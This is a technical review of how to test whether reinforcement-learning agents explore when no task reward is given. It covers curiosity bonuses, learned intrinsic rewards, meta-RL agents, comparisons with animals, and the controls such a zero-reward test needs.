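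Burda and colleagues put a television of this kind in a virtual maze of nine rooms, with a reward in the last room. The agents could change the channel, and they received a curiosity bonus based on prediction error. The television drastically slowed their learning, although some reached the reward consistently after long training.

Rewarding agents for reaching new places, rather than for seeing unpredictable observations, only partly stops them from being drawn to noise. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested agents in a world where half the cells produced random observations. Raw prediction error failed completely as a reward. An agent rewarded for the novelty of its state did not get stuck in the noise, but late in training it still spent about 47% of its time in the noisy half, because a state can be new whether or not there is anything to learn there.

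Hou and colleagues instead reward learning progress, which is the drop in prediction error from one version of the agent's model to the next. In a simplified example, the error in a new room falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25, so the agent receives rewards of 0.5 and then 0.25. The error stays at 1 in front of the television, so the agent receives no reward there. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes this change as a move from what surprises the agent to "what the agent is coming to understand".

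Noise can distort the measurement even if the agent isn't drawn to it. The random agent in Minecraft had no bonus of any kind, but its camera movements were enough to give it the top score. The test environments in *CIG* (2026) would also let an agent trigger this distortion. In one, an agent in a maze can recolour the walls unpredictably without moving. Each recolouring can add a new image to the agent's record and so raise an entropy calculated from images, without changing the agent's coverage of the maze.

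## How do agents trained with curiosity rewards behave without task reward?

A zero-reward test needs positive controls, which are agents known to have been trained with an exploration bonus. If the test fails to detect the bonus in an agent trained only on curiosity rewards, a negative result for another agent means little. But people who say that such an agent "explores without reward" may mean any of three things.

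- **No extrinsic reward in training.** The agent learned from its bonus alone.
- **No extrinsic reward at test.** The task pays nothing, but the bonus may still be changing the agent's weights.
- **No bonus at test.** The experimenter has frozen the policy and the bonus no longer affects it, so all that remains is what the bonus taught the agent earlier.

The same agent can behave very differently depending on which of these apply.

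### Mario by day and by night

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, rewarded agents for failing to predict what their own actions would do. One network turns each image into a list of features. It learns which features to keep by guessing, from two successive images, what action the agent took between them. Another network predicts the next features from the current ones and the action. The bonus is the scaled error of that prediction:

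r_int = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

Here φ is the actual features, φ̂ is the predicted features, and η is a scaling factor. Leaves moving in the wind don't help predict the agent's action, so the features don't need to include them, and the agent gets no bonus for watching them.

With this bonus and no extrinsic reward, an agent in a nine-room maze built from the game Doom learned to follow corridors, and it often crossed the whole map in one episode. An agent acting at random often got stuck against a wall. The published comparison consists of three example maps for the curious agent and two for the random one, so it's hard to say how large the average difference was.

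In Super Mario Bros., the agent crossed over 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, again without any reward from the game. A pit 38% of the way through stopped it from going much further. Jumping the pit takes an exact sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, and an agent that falls in never finds out what is on the other side. How far the agent got therefore depended on its skill as well as its curiosity.

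Pathak and colleagues then ran the Level 1 policy on two later levels without further training. The policy sees only images, so freezing it removes the bonus completely. They compared it with a copy that continued to train on the bonus in the new level and with a new agent trained there from scratch. These are the mean distances that each agent covered:

| Agent | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
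| Level 1 policy, frozen | 32 | 319 |
| Level 1 policy, trained further on the bonus | 466 | 98 |
| New agent, same amount of training on the bonus | 400 | 12 |

The agent had averaged 711 on Level 1. The frozen policy did badly on Level 2, probably because that level takes place at night, whereas Level 3 is a daytime level that looks much like Level 1. An experimenter who used this agent as a positive control would conclude that the test works on Level 3 but not on Level 2.

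The Level 3 results are stranger because the frozen policy went about three times as far as the copy that was still learning from its curiosity bonus. The researchers attribute this to the learning agent reaching a point it couldn't get past. It had already learned everything before that point, so the bonus fell to almost zero and the policy slowly degenerated, which they compare to boredom. Turning off the bonus can therefore make an agent look more curious if we measure curiosity by distance. But distance can overstate curiosity in this game, because running right and jumping gets an agent a long way, and a frozen habit of doing that might be enough to explain the result.

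### Fifty-four environments without a score

Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They removed the signal that tells the learning algorithm an episode has ended, because it can reveal information about the task's reward. In Breakout, for example, an agent rewarded for every step it stays alive will score well without ever seeing the score. They note that earlier experiments without extrinsic reward had neglected this problem. With the signal removed, dying only returns the agent to the start of the game. The agents still learned to avoid dying, apparently because they had seen the start many times and could predict it well, so it earned them little curiosity reward.

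Agents that predicted features learned with Pathak and colleagues' method outscored a random agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents that predicted the output of a fixed random network did so in 70%. In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random ones. A test that used game score to detect curiosity would therefore miss it in at least a quarter of the games, even though these agents learned only from the curiosity bonus.

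A high score can also mislead. In Breakout, breaking bricks creates patterns that are harder to predict, so the curious agent breaks bricks and its score rises. Someone who saw only the finished agent would probably assume it had trained on points.

### How do curious agents compare with animals?

We could also judge a positive control by comparing it with an animal that explores without reward. In *Neurobehavior of Exploring AI Agents*, Kauvar, Doyle and Haber (2023) put Plan2Explore, a leading curiosity-driven agent, into a simulated 3D labyrinth. It resembled animals in some respects but explored far less efficiently than mice. This doesn't necessarily mean that its curiosity was weaker. The mice that Rosenberg and colleagues recorded owed most of their efficiency to a few turning habits, which may be innate, and an artificial agent has to learn such habits from scratch. A zero-reward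 test that required an agent to explore as efficiently as a mouse could therefore reject a curious agent that explores inefficiently.

Larval zebrafish swim to hold their position when the scene in front of them drifts. If an experimenter fixes a fish's head in place so that swimming has no effect, the fish tries for a while, gives up, and later tries again. In *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025) trained simulated fish in this situation with four existing intrinsic rewards, based on prediction error, novelty, disagreement between models, and learning progress. These simulated fish eventually settled into either constant swimming or complete passivity.

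Only the researchers' own reward, 3M-Progress, made the simulated fish keep switching as real fish do. It compares two models of the world: a fixed one from earlier experience of swimming freely, and one that the fish learns in its current situation. If εₜ is the gap between their predictions and ε̂ₜ is a running average of that gap, the reward is

r_int = |ε̂ₜ − εₜ|

When the fish swims and nothing happens, the gap is large. After a while a large gap becomes normal and brings little reward, so the fish gets more reward by stopping, which shrinks the gap. Once a small gap is normal, the fish gets more reward by swimming again. The older model never changes, so this reward doesn't run out as the fish learns.

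"No external reward" needs some qualification. All the simulated fish received a penalty for moving, which might explain why some became passive once their bonus had faded. The fixed model also came from a phase in which Keller and colleagues rewarded the fish for regaining its position and then resting. They compared the fish over the course of training, with the bonuses active throughout.

The 3M-Progress fish also matched brain recordings from real zebrafish, accounting for nearly all the variation in activity that a model could be expected to explain. But the test compared activity patterns around the moments when the fish switched between swimming and resting, so it is good evidence about how fish give up but weaker evidence about curiosity in general. The simulated fish that failed to match are at least as informative for a zero-reward test, because a fish that has permanently stopped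 moving would look as if it never had an intrinsic reward.

**Fruit flies.** The experiment closest to a zero-reward test with positive controls is in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026). It used no extrinsic reward in training or at test, and no bonus at test.

1. The researchers trained 20 policies for a simulated fly, each with a different intrinsic reward as its only learning signal. Ten times a second, the policy chose one of seven behaviours, such as walking forward, turning left or grooming. The training arenas contained obstacles and smells.
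2. They froze every policy.
3. They fixed the simulated fly's head in place above a ball that it could turn by walking, and set its vision and smell to zero. Each policy ran nine times for 30 minutes, to match recordings of nine real flies walking in the dark.

With 9 of the 20 intrinsic rewards, the fly made no turns or turned in only one direction in some test runs, whereas real flies turn both ways. If turning were the sign of exploration, the test would have missed nearly half of its positive controls. The sudden loss of sight and smell may partly explain this, as with the night level in Mario. The threshold may also matter, because only rotations faster than 200 degrees per second counted as turns.

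Untrained networks, which had never received a reward, had an average balance of left and right turns close to that of real flies. Random sampling of actions was enough to produce this match, so a test based on the average would have suggested that the networks had a fly-like drive.

The best overall match came from a method called DIAYN. It gives the policy a skill number and rewards it when another network can predict that number from what the fly senses. It also rewards varied actions within each skill, but it doesn't reward novelty as such. Kutscher and colleagues gave each of the nine runs one number, and the runs differed in turning bias much as individual flies do. An untrained DIAYN network given skill numbers on the same schedule varied far less, so most of the variety came from training.

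The DIAYN network's activity also predicted the direction of a turn 8 to 15 seconds ahead with 82% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for activity in a region of the fly's brain and 50% for guessing. However, the simulated fly's movements in the same period predicted the direction with 75% accuracy, so they contained much of the same predictive information.

DIAYN is an awkward positive control because much of the variety in its behaviour comes from using different skills in different runs. A single run might favour left turns for half an hour, so an experimenter who tested only one skill could easily conclude that the agent had no tendency to explore. They would need to test several skills to see the range of behaviour it had learned.

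### A reward for opening empty boxes

In all these experiments, a designer decided what counted as interesting. Singh and colleagues instead searched for the internal reward that would make a simulated animal eat the most over its life. The animal lived on a 6 × 6 grid with boxes in two corners. A closed box could contain food, which escaped unless the animal ate it on the step right after opening the box. Each animal started out knowing nothing and learned from the internal reward it was given.

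The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the animal had just eaten and whether each box was closed, half-open or open. In the more interesting version, the animal lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000. The best reward function they found for this version was:

| Situation | Internal reward |
|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.5 |
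| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 |
| Hungry, a box half-open | −0.01 |
| Hungry, otherwise | −0.05 |

While the animal is hungry, opening a box gives it 0.04 more reward than any other action, because the extra reward depends on a box being half-open, which happens only just after the animal opens one. In the first half of its life, the animal ran between the boxes and opened them even though they were empty. By the time food arrived, it had already learned to reach and open them.

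Within a single life, the agent was rewarded for opening boxes before opening them led to food. But the search scored each reward function on the food eaten over whole lives, including the second half, and selected this one because opening boxes eventually led to food. If the boxes had stayed empty for all 20,000 steps, every reward function would have scored zero and there would have been no basis for choosing among them.

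In a zero-reward test during the first half of its life, the animal would keep opening boxes without food, which would suggest an intrinsic drive. It does have one in the sense of a built-in reward, but this isn't curiosity, because the 0.04 reward doesn't shrink as the boxes become familiar. If the food never came, an animal that kept learning from this reward would have reason to keep opening the same two boxes indefinitely. It would score well on persistence, but badly on coverage or information gain once it knew the grid.

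Singh and colleagues also looked for the best reward function that depended only on eating, which serves as a useful negative control. It gave 0.5 for having just eaten and −0.01 at all other times. Animals with this reward also explored efficiently. Their initial estimates were close to zero and so slightly too high, which pushed them toward untried actions, like the greedy agent with three failing arms. When the researchers required the reward for not eating to be exactly zero, this effect disappeared and the animals did much worse. Thus a small constant penalty can produce exploration in an agent that is rewarded only for food.

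An earlier experiment by the same group shows how easily we could over-interpret the box-opening. In Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, animals needed to drink because they couldn't eat while thirsty, but drinking added nothing directly to their fitness. The best internal reward was −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so quenching thirst while hungry improved the reward by 0.04, the same difference as for opening a box. If the food disappeared, this animal would still have a reason to drink, but we wouldn't call it curious. The box-opening animal has the same kind of reason to continue, and we are inclined to call it playful because of what it does.

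### Learned rewards that stop asking for exploration

Searching through thousands of reward functions works only when the functions are simple. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) instead trained a recurrent network to produce the reward.

1. A new agent with a random policy starts its life in a new task.
2. The reward network reads everything that has happened in that life so far, including the extrinsic rewards, and outputs an intrinsic reward.
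3. The agent learns from the intrinsic reward alone.
4. The researchers adjust the reward network so that agents collect more extrinsic reward over their whole lives.

In one task, each agent lived for 200 episodes in a set of rooms with an invisible goal that stayed in the same place throughout. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and from then on to go straight back to it. Other agents trained on extrinsic reward plus a standard bonus, either for rarely visited places or for the prediction errors that Pathak and colleagues used. Those bonuses kept encouraging exploration after the agent had found the goal, which interfered with returning to it.

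The learned reward is intrinsic in the sense that the agent's own reward network computes it and it is the only reward the agent learns from, but it encourages instrumental exploration. This is clearer in another task, where the values of three objects changed from one life to the next. A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward encouraged agents to try A and C but discouraged them from touching B. B's value was just as uncertain as C's, but it could never be positive.

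Nobody has reported a zero-reward test on these agents, but their design suggests they would pass it. If the experimenter removed the goal from the rooms, the agent's history would look like that of an unlucky search, so the reward network would presumably keep rewarding visits to unvisited places. An agent with a novelty bonus would also pass. The two agents would differ after finding a goal, because only the novelty bonus would still reward exploration.

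If the experimenter left the goal in place and only set its reward to zero, the result would be harder to predict. Each episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, and the reward network also receives the end-of-episode signal as input. Because that signal coincides with finding the goal, it might cause the network to stop rewarding exploration even though the agent had received no task reward. This would affect the agent's behavior only if its policy were still being updated.

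Sandbrink, Christian and colleagues designed an agent that explores at first and then stops, largely regardless of the reward it gets (*Using adaptive intrinsic motivation in RL to model learning across development*). The agent chooses among ten arms for 100 steps. Half the weight in its choices comes from a simple learner that estimates each arm's reward. The other half comes from a recurrent network that the researchers trained on extrinsic reward over 500,000 lives. In their basic task, the network's only input is which arms the agent has pulled. They call its contribution intrinsic because it doesn't depend on any reward within the agent's life.

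After training, the network spread its preferences over the arms early in a lifetime and concentrated them on a single arm later, which is roughly the opposite of what a count-based bonus does.

If every arm gave zero reward, the simple learner's estimates would stay at their starting value of 0, so that half of the agent would have no preference. The network can't detect the zeros, so it would probably still explore for a while and then settle on an arm. The missing reward would not cause this decline in exploration, and a run with normal rewards should show a similar one, but to an experimenter it would look just like extinction.

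### Practising when nothing is at stake

In *How Should an Agent Practice?*, Rajendran, Lewis and colleagues (2020) trained agents that alternated between matches, which gave extrinsic reward, and practice, which didn't. During practice the agents learned from an intrinsic reward, which the researchers adjusted according to whether practising improved the agents' results in matches.

In one experiment, an agent had to carry rubbish from the left end of a corridor to a bin at the right end. At the start of training, the best practice reward encouraged the agent to go right. After 200 matches, the agent could reliably deliver one load, and the best practice reward encouraged it to go back for more. The reward changed with what the agent still needed to learn for its matches, but someone who watched only the practice sessions might think the agent had become bored with one activity and interested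 in another.

In the next experiments, agents practised Pong against a wall instead of an opponent, and PacMan without ghosts. In both games, agents that practised learned faster per match than agents that only played matches. In Pong, practice helped more than spending the same time on extra matches. Practising with a fixed random reward worked very poorly, so the agents' usual activity during practice wasn't aimless.

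A zero-reward test during practice would find an agent that stays active without extrinsic reward. Rajendran and colleagues chose the agent's intrinsic reward entirely to increase future extrinsic reward, but a test within a practice session wouldn't reveal this. The agent also has an input that indicates whether it is in practice or in a match, so it can learn a different policy for each. If an experimenter set the reward to zero and left this input on "match", a frozen agent might play as if points were available, whereas the same weights could produce quite different behaviour with the input on "practice". The test result would then depend on the input setting, even though the reward was zero both times.

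## How do agents trained only on task reward explore?

The zero-reward test is mainly meant for agents that explore even though they were trained without an exploration bonus. Several groups have built agents of roughly this kind. Their results are good evidence that reward alone can produce exploration, but provide much less evidence about what such agents do once the reward stops.

### Three conditions for exploration

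Rentschler and Roberts proposed that an agent trained only to earn reward will explore if three conditions hold. Its tasks must repeat, so that what it learns stays useful. It must remember earlier episodes, and its training must credit early actions for reward in later episodes. They tested this by removing one condition at a time.

The agent was Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model retrained to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. It learned from recordings of random play and received no bonus. The tasks were a three-armed bandit and Frozen Lake, a small grid with a goal and several holes, where reaching the goal after t steps gave a reward of 1/t. Each bandit or grid stayed the same for a random number of episodes before a new one replaced it.

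Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and an agent that already knows the best choice gets 1. The full agent's tasks lasted 30 episodes on average, and its memory held 1,024 tokens (the units of text the model reads). Each of the other rows shows the result of changing one thing.

| Version | Bandit | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| Tasks last 10 episodes on average | 0.509 | 0.441 |
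| Tasks last 3 episodes on average | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| Tasks last 1 episode | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Memory of 128 tokens | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.052 | – |
| No credit across episodes | No appreciable drop | 0.408 |

On the bandit, the full agent beat Thompson sampling, which scored 0.614. So an agent with no incentive to explore can do as well as a method designed to explore.

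The collapses are harder to interpret, because Rentschler and Roberts infer exploration mostly from the reward earned. If every pull is on a new bandit, no agent can do better than chance on average, so its score will be near 0 however much it explores. An agent with too little memory could also try every arm without benefiting, because it forgets the results. The agents may therefore have kept exploring even though their scores show that they stopped benefiting from it.

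They also report where the agent went in one grid, over ten runs. The agent spent 85% of its first three episodes on two squares, the start and the one below it. Visitation entropy, calculated from their percentages, is about 1.8 bits in episodes 1–3, 2.3 bits in episodes 4–7 and 2.2 bits after that. By this measure the agent explored least at the start, although they describe broad exploration early on and more focused behaviour later. This may be because some runs spent a lot of time walking into walls. The clearest sign of learning is that the time spent in holes fell from about 9% to 0.2%.

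In some runs, the agent found the goal early by chance and then stopped exploring. We would expect this if it explored to get reward, but a habit of stopping at the first success would produce the same behavior.

### Exploring without looking ahead

The most surprising result, in the last row of the table, is that the agent did about as well on the bandit without credit across episodes as with it. Without that credit, training gives the agent no reason to give up reward now for information it can use later.

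Rentschler and Roberts explain this by what they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. Ordinary Thompson sampling works as follows.

1. For each arm, draw a random value from the range of payout probabilities that the evidence allows, with likelier values drawn more often.
2. Pull the arm with the highest draw.
3. Update the evidence and repeat.

Suppose arm A is known to give a reward 60% of the time and nobody has tried arm B. With a uniform prior, B's expected reward rate is 50%, so a greedy agent never tries it. Thompson sampling draws a value for B uniformly between 0 and 1 and tries B if the value exceeds 0.6, which happens 40% of the time. It explores because its estimates are noisy where it has little data, not because it plans ahead or assigns value to information.

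A network trained to predict reward should output an average rather than a random draw. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the transformer's estimates still vary with incidental details of a long context, and that this variation approximates drawing from the range of likely rewards. Picking the highest estimate would then amount to Thompson sampling. The idea is plausible because other researchers have achieved efficient exploration without an exploration bonus by deliberately randomising an agent's value estimates.

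Their main evidence is that, across repeated runs of the same bandit, the agent's choices varied a lot at first and became more consistent with experience. But a deterministic greedy agent could also produce this pattern. Its early choices would differ between runs because different pulls had succeeded, and they would converge as each run accumulated evidence about the same arms. Constant noise in the estimates would produce it too, since a small error can change the choice only while the arms look about equally good.

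A better test would compare contexts in which the arms have the same estimated payouts but different numbers of pulls, because Thompson sampling predicts more variable choices when there have been fewer pulls. The bandit baselines were Thompson sampling, random play, a method that occasionally picks a random arm, and an agent that knew the answer. It would also help to compare the agent with a greedy one that starts from a sensible prior, since that agent will rotate through failing arms without any randomness in its choices.

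Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge that the mechanism has no theoretical proof and may not carry over to more complex settings. In the grid, removing credit across episodes lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.408. They take this to mean that noisy estimates are a poor substitute for foresight when rewards are far away. A simpler explanation for why the score stayed well above 0 is that finding the goal earns reward in the same episode, so the agent still had a reason to search without credit for later episodes.

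The zero-reward test assumes that an agent explores either for its own sake or to earn more reward later. If pseudo-Thompson sampling is real, this assumption would fail for agents that do it, because their exploration would be a by-product of how they estimate reward.

Credit across episodes seems to matter in harder tasks. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained one version of a language model on single attempts at games such as Minesweeper. They trained another on sequences of three attempts, in which earlier attempts received credit for later success and the model wrote a reflection after each failure. On Minesweeper, the second version won less often than the best single-attempt method on the first attempt (44.1% against 52.0%) but more often within three attempts (74.4% against 55.1%).

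The agent seems to have given up some early success to learn about the board, but the single-attempt method also practised first attempts three times as much, which could explain the difference on its own. Giving later attempts more weight in training doesn't always help, either. A high weight worked best in Minesweeper, while a moderate one worked best in Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and a simulated shopping task.

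Jiang and colleagues also measured how much the agents' sequences of moves varied. Training on three attempts preserved more variety than training on one. The untrained model's sequences varied the most, but it won only 4.5% of its Minesweeper games on the first attempt.

### What would a run with zeros add?

Rentschler and Roberts did not run a zero-reward condition. With no reward to measure, an experimenter would have to count the arms or squares the agent tried, and that count would show whether the weaker versions had stopped exploring.

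If the full agent kept switching arms on the bandit, we would learn little, because Thompson sampling, foresight and simple greed all predict switching when every arm fails. Comparing it with the agent trained on one-episode tasks would be more informative, because that agent never had a reason to respond to past rewards. If the one-episode agent switched arms just as much as the full agent, the switching would probably come from the network itself or from the context, and not require training on repeated tasks.

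Before each test, Rentschler and Roberts filled the agent's context with random play, which calls for care in interpreting the results. If that play comes from the bandit or grid being tested, some of the exploring is already done. If it contains rewards, the agent starts the zero-reward run with evidence that rewards exist. A network that continues patterns in its input might also act randomly partly because that input is random.

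The agent's limited memory also makes persistent searching weaker evidence of intrinsic exploration. Each step in the grid takes up at least three tokens, for an action, an observation and a reward, so a 1,024-token memory holds at most about 340 steps. Suppose the experimenter removes the goal and the agent searches all 16 squares. Once the early steps drop out of memory, the agent has no record of what it searched in them. It could therefore keep searching the same small grid forever, purely to find reward.

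### An explorer that ignores its own reward

Agents trained on reward can also learn not to explore. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) describes how this happens. Early in training, an agent is bad at using what it finds, so it loses reward by exploring and gains little in return. Training therefore discourages exploration before the agent has learned to benefit from it.

In one bandit problem, a safe arm always gives a reward of 0.5, while the others average 0, though some may give much more. In four of five training runs, RL², a standard meta-RL method, learned to pull only the safe arm. When the safe arm's reward was 0 instead, RL² explored and did well. The same method produces an exploring agent when one reward changes, so an experimenter who saw only the first agent could easily misread its failure to explore as a lack of curiosity.

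Norman and Clune's solution, First-Explore, trains two policies that share most of one network.

- The exploit policy tries to earn as much as possible in one episode, given what the explore policy has found.
- The explore policy tries to gather information for the exploit policy. Its own reward doesn't count.

During training, an explore episode counts as informative if the exploit episode after it earns more reward than any earlier exploit episode. The explore policy learns to imitate its own informative episodes. After training, the combined agent explores for a fixed number of episodes and exploits for the rest. Norman and Clune choose the number of explore episodes that gives the highest total reward.

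| Environment | First-Explore | RL² | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with a safe arm | 127.7 | 56.1 | 123.3 (Thompson sampling) |
| Dark Treasure Rooms | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 (VariBAD) |
| Ray Maze | 0.47 | 0 | 0.07 (HyperX) |

In Dark Treasure Rooms, the explore policy gives up immediate reward to find items that can be collected again later. The agent moves around a grid that it can't see, where some squares hold an item worth between −4 and 2. An unknown item gives a reward of −1 on average. Only a third of the items have positive value, averaging 1, so trying an unknown item increases expected total reward only if the item is available for more than three later episodes. RL² and VariBAD learned to hardly move. First-Explore walked into unknown items for two episodes and then went back for the good ones.

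The explore policy is therefore a clear case of exploring without seeking reward, since it incurs losses that no reward in its own episode can make up for. Its training suggests that it doesn't explore for the sake of exploring, because an explore episode was worth imitating only if it helped the exploit policy earn more.

*Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Stadie, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes E-RL², a method that lets an agent see its rewards during exploratory episodes but counts only the rewards from later episodes when updating its weights. The agent can therefore learn to explore in ways that ignore immediate reward but increase reward later. A zero-reward test does the reverse, since the agent sees zeros but its training counted real rewards.

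One objection is that animal curiosity also evolved because it was useful, so if being selected for usefulness disqualifies the explore policy, it should disqualify a curious child as well. Norman and Clune themselves suggest that with enough computing power and suitable training tasks, First-Explore could "develop intrinsic motivations such as an analogue of curiosity". *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (2020) more explicitly selects curiosity for its usefulness, by searching a large space of programs for a curiosity reward that helps agents do well across many environments.

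So an agent's origin can't settle the question, and we have to look at what the agent does with information it can't use. We can make a fairly specific prediction for First-Explore because Norman and Clune trained its explore policy only on the next exploit episode. Suppose that a note in one room explains how to read a map in another, and the agent has time to visit only one room per episode. Reading the note wouldn't help in the next exploit episode but would help in the one after. A curious agent has a reason to read it, but First-Explore's training gives the explore policy no reason to.

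The prediction isn't certain, because the explore policy imitates whole informative episodes, including any pointless detours. If the policy did read the note, we would have to check whether that was a habit left over from imitating those episodes.

*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) uses "curiosity" to mean gathering only the information a given task requires, and it explicitly distinguishes this from intrinsic motivation. Its agent is therefore an instrumental explorer by this report's definitions, although the word "curious" could suggest otherwise.

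A zero-reward run of First-Explore would also be hard to interpret. The combined agent would explore for a fixed number of episodes and then switch to its exploit policy, whatever rewards it had seen, and the switch could look like extinction. Its behavior after the switch would depend on the training environment. If unknown items had an average reward of −1 in training, the exploit policy should stay put. Norman and Clune also trained agents in a version where items are worth between 0 and 2. There the exploit policy should keep trying new squares, so that agent might never appear to stop exploring.

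### Foraging in unfamiliar places

Bandits and small grids leave little room for complex exploration. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained agents in ForageWorld, a 96 × 96 grid with lakes, predators and patches of cows that run out as the agent eats them. The agent sees only the 9 × 11 area around it. It gets a reward of 0.5 per step if its health, food, water and energy are all above half, and 0.2 less for each one that falls below.

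The agent was a recurrent network with 512 units, trained for three billion steps. The researchers then froze its weights and put it in arenas it had never seen. It first explored in loops, leaving the starting point, coming back, and setting off again in a new direction, and gradually covered most of the arena. These loops resemble the search paths of ants and bees. Later it travelled directly between remembered food patches, but still explored a little along the way. Agents without memory got stuck circling small areas and died much sooner.

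In a later article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) write that the objective had "no exploration incentive beyond the demands of survival" and that they hadn't expected such structured exploration. Their description of the objective is nearly right, but training also included a small entropy bonus (weight 0.01) and an extra objective that made the network predict the agent's position.

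Neither the entropy bonus nor the position objective explains the loops very well. An entropy bonus favours random actions, but the loops are systematic. When the researchers removed the position objective, the agents moved in much the same way, although they did worse in large arenas. The best explanation is probably that an agent that doesn't know where the food is will eventually starve.

The researchers analysed 7,978 decisions about which known patch to visit next, pooled across five agents. The agents strongly preferred patches they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows, and tended to avoid patches where they had met predators. They also slightly preferred patches where they had predicted their own position less accurately, which the 2026 article tentatively interprets as a way of reducing uncertainty.

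This last preference is the closest thing in the study to seeking information for its own sake, but the evidence is weak. The statistical model didn't include how far each patch was from the agent or from the starting point. If position errors grow with distance, the agents may have preferred distant patches for some other reason. Even if they were reducing uncertainty, they may have done so because knowing where they are helps them find food.

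The researchers could also predict an agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead from its network activity, which suggests some form of planning. Without the position objective, these predictions were no better than chance, so the result is a poor example of what training on reward alone produces.

Setting the reward to zero would have no effect on these agents, because their weights are frozen and reward isn't one of their inputs. They observe their own food, water, energy and health. A more meaningful test would be to keep all four at their maximum and check whether the agent still explores. Its situation would then be similar to that of the labyrinth mice, which had food and water at home. Even if the agent did explore, it might be looking for food to eat later, as it had to in training.

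*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes another agent that explores without seeing its reward. It trained on a huge variety of games in a simulated 3D world and receives a description of its goal. In one test, it had to put a purple cube near both a black and a yellow one while keeping those two apart. It rearranged the cubes repeatedly for most of a minute, looked at the results, and stopped when an arrangement happened to satisfy the goal.

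The agent stopped because of what it saw, so withholding reward for the right arrangement would have made no difference. In another test, the agent needed to reach a higher floor but had no ramp, and it started throwing objects around. The paper suggests that it may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or that it may have learned to disturb its surroundings when it doesn't know what to do. The second would be a habit that persists without any prospect of reward, but a few recorded episodes aren't enough to determine which interpretation is right.

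### Has anyone run the test?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the direct experiment of taking a meta-RL agent trained only on task reward, fixing its reward input at zero and measuring how much it explores.

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a transformer to find its way to rewards in grids and branching mazes, and in one analysis they set every reward in its context to zero. This resembles a zero-reward test of exploration, but they did it to study the network's internal representations. A fixed exploratory policy had also collected the experience in the context, so there was no exploration by the transformer itself to measure.

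*Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) manipulated rewards more directly, in language models that tried a task repeatedly and could see their earlier attempts and rewards. It compared true rewards with random rewards, no rewards, and reversed rewards, which made the best attempt appear to be the worst. Seeing earlier attempts improved performance, but the rewards attached to them made little difference. The study measured performance rather than exploration, and its models were not meta-RL agents like those Rentschler and Roberts trained.

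Anyone who runs the missing zero-reward experiment on a language model would first have to show that changing the rewards changes what the agent does, because the agent may see the zeros without being affected by them.

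## How should a zero-reward test be designed?

The missing experiment needs an agent that can detect that its reward is zero, and it has to account for the searching that an agent seeking only reward would do anyway. Several other factors can also keep an agent moving, and each needs its own control.

### Other reasons an agent keeps moving

Randomness left over from training, for instance from an entropy bonus, can carry an agent into new rooms. To check for this, the experimenter can rerun the agent so that it always takes its most probable action. If it still explores, randomness wasn't the cause, but if it gets stuck against a wall, the result is unclear, because a little randomness might have freed it. Replaying the agent's actions in shuffled order also helps, because this preserves how often it turns but removes any connection with what it sees.

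A network can also cover a lot of ground without having learned anything. In *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies*, Adamczyk (2025) showed that untrained policy networks tend to travel in nearly straight lines. Neighbouring positions are similar inputs, and a smooth network gives similar outputs for them, so the agent keeps repeating roughly the same step. After t steps, its distance from the straight path set by its first action is at most

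½ · δ · L_a · L_π · t²

where δ is the longest possible step, L_a is how strongly a change of action changes the next position, and L_π is how quickly the network's output changes from place to place. Because of the t², this guarantees a straight path only for a short time, and the model is a simple one. But an agent like this could score full coverage in a corridor. When Adamczyk added a barrier with a narrow gap, the straight-moving agents often failed to get through. A test layout therefore needs branches and dead ends, and an untrained network belongs among the comparison agents.

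A long run of zeros may also be unlike anything the agent experienced in training. More varied training can help. In the video game CoinRun, the usual training levels have a coin at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with a coin placed anywhere. By analogy, an agent that will face a zero-reward test should train partly on tasks that never give a reward.

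Visible objects may still signal reward to an agent after the reward has been removed, and it can be hard to tell which object matters. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that agents trained with the coin at the end of the level often ran past it when it was elsewhere. *CoinRun* (2023) shows one such agent stuck jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin visible behind the agent. If an experimenter had removed the coin for a zero-reward test, this jumping might have looked like a determined search, even though the agent had never been looking for the coin.

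Some objects attract an agent for reasons unrelated to the task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model walk to a goal in small grids, some of which contained a key but no door. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

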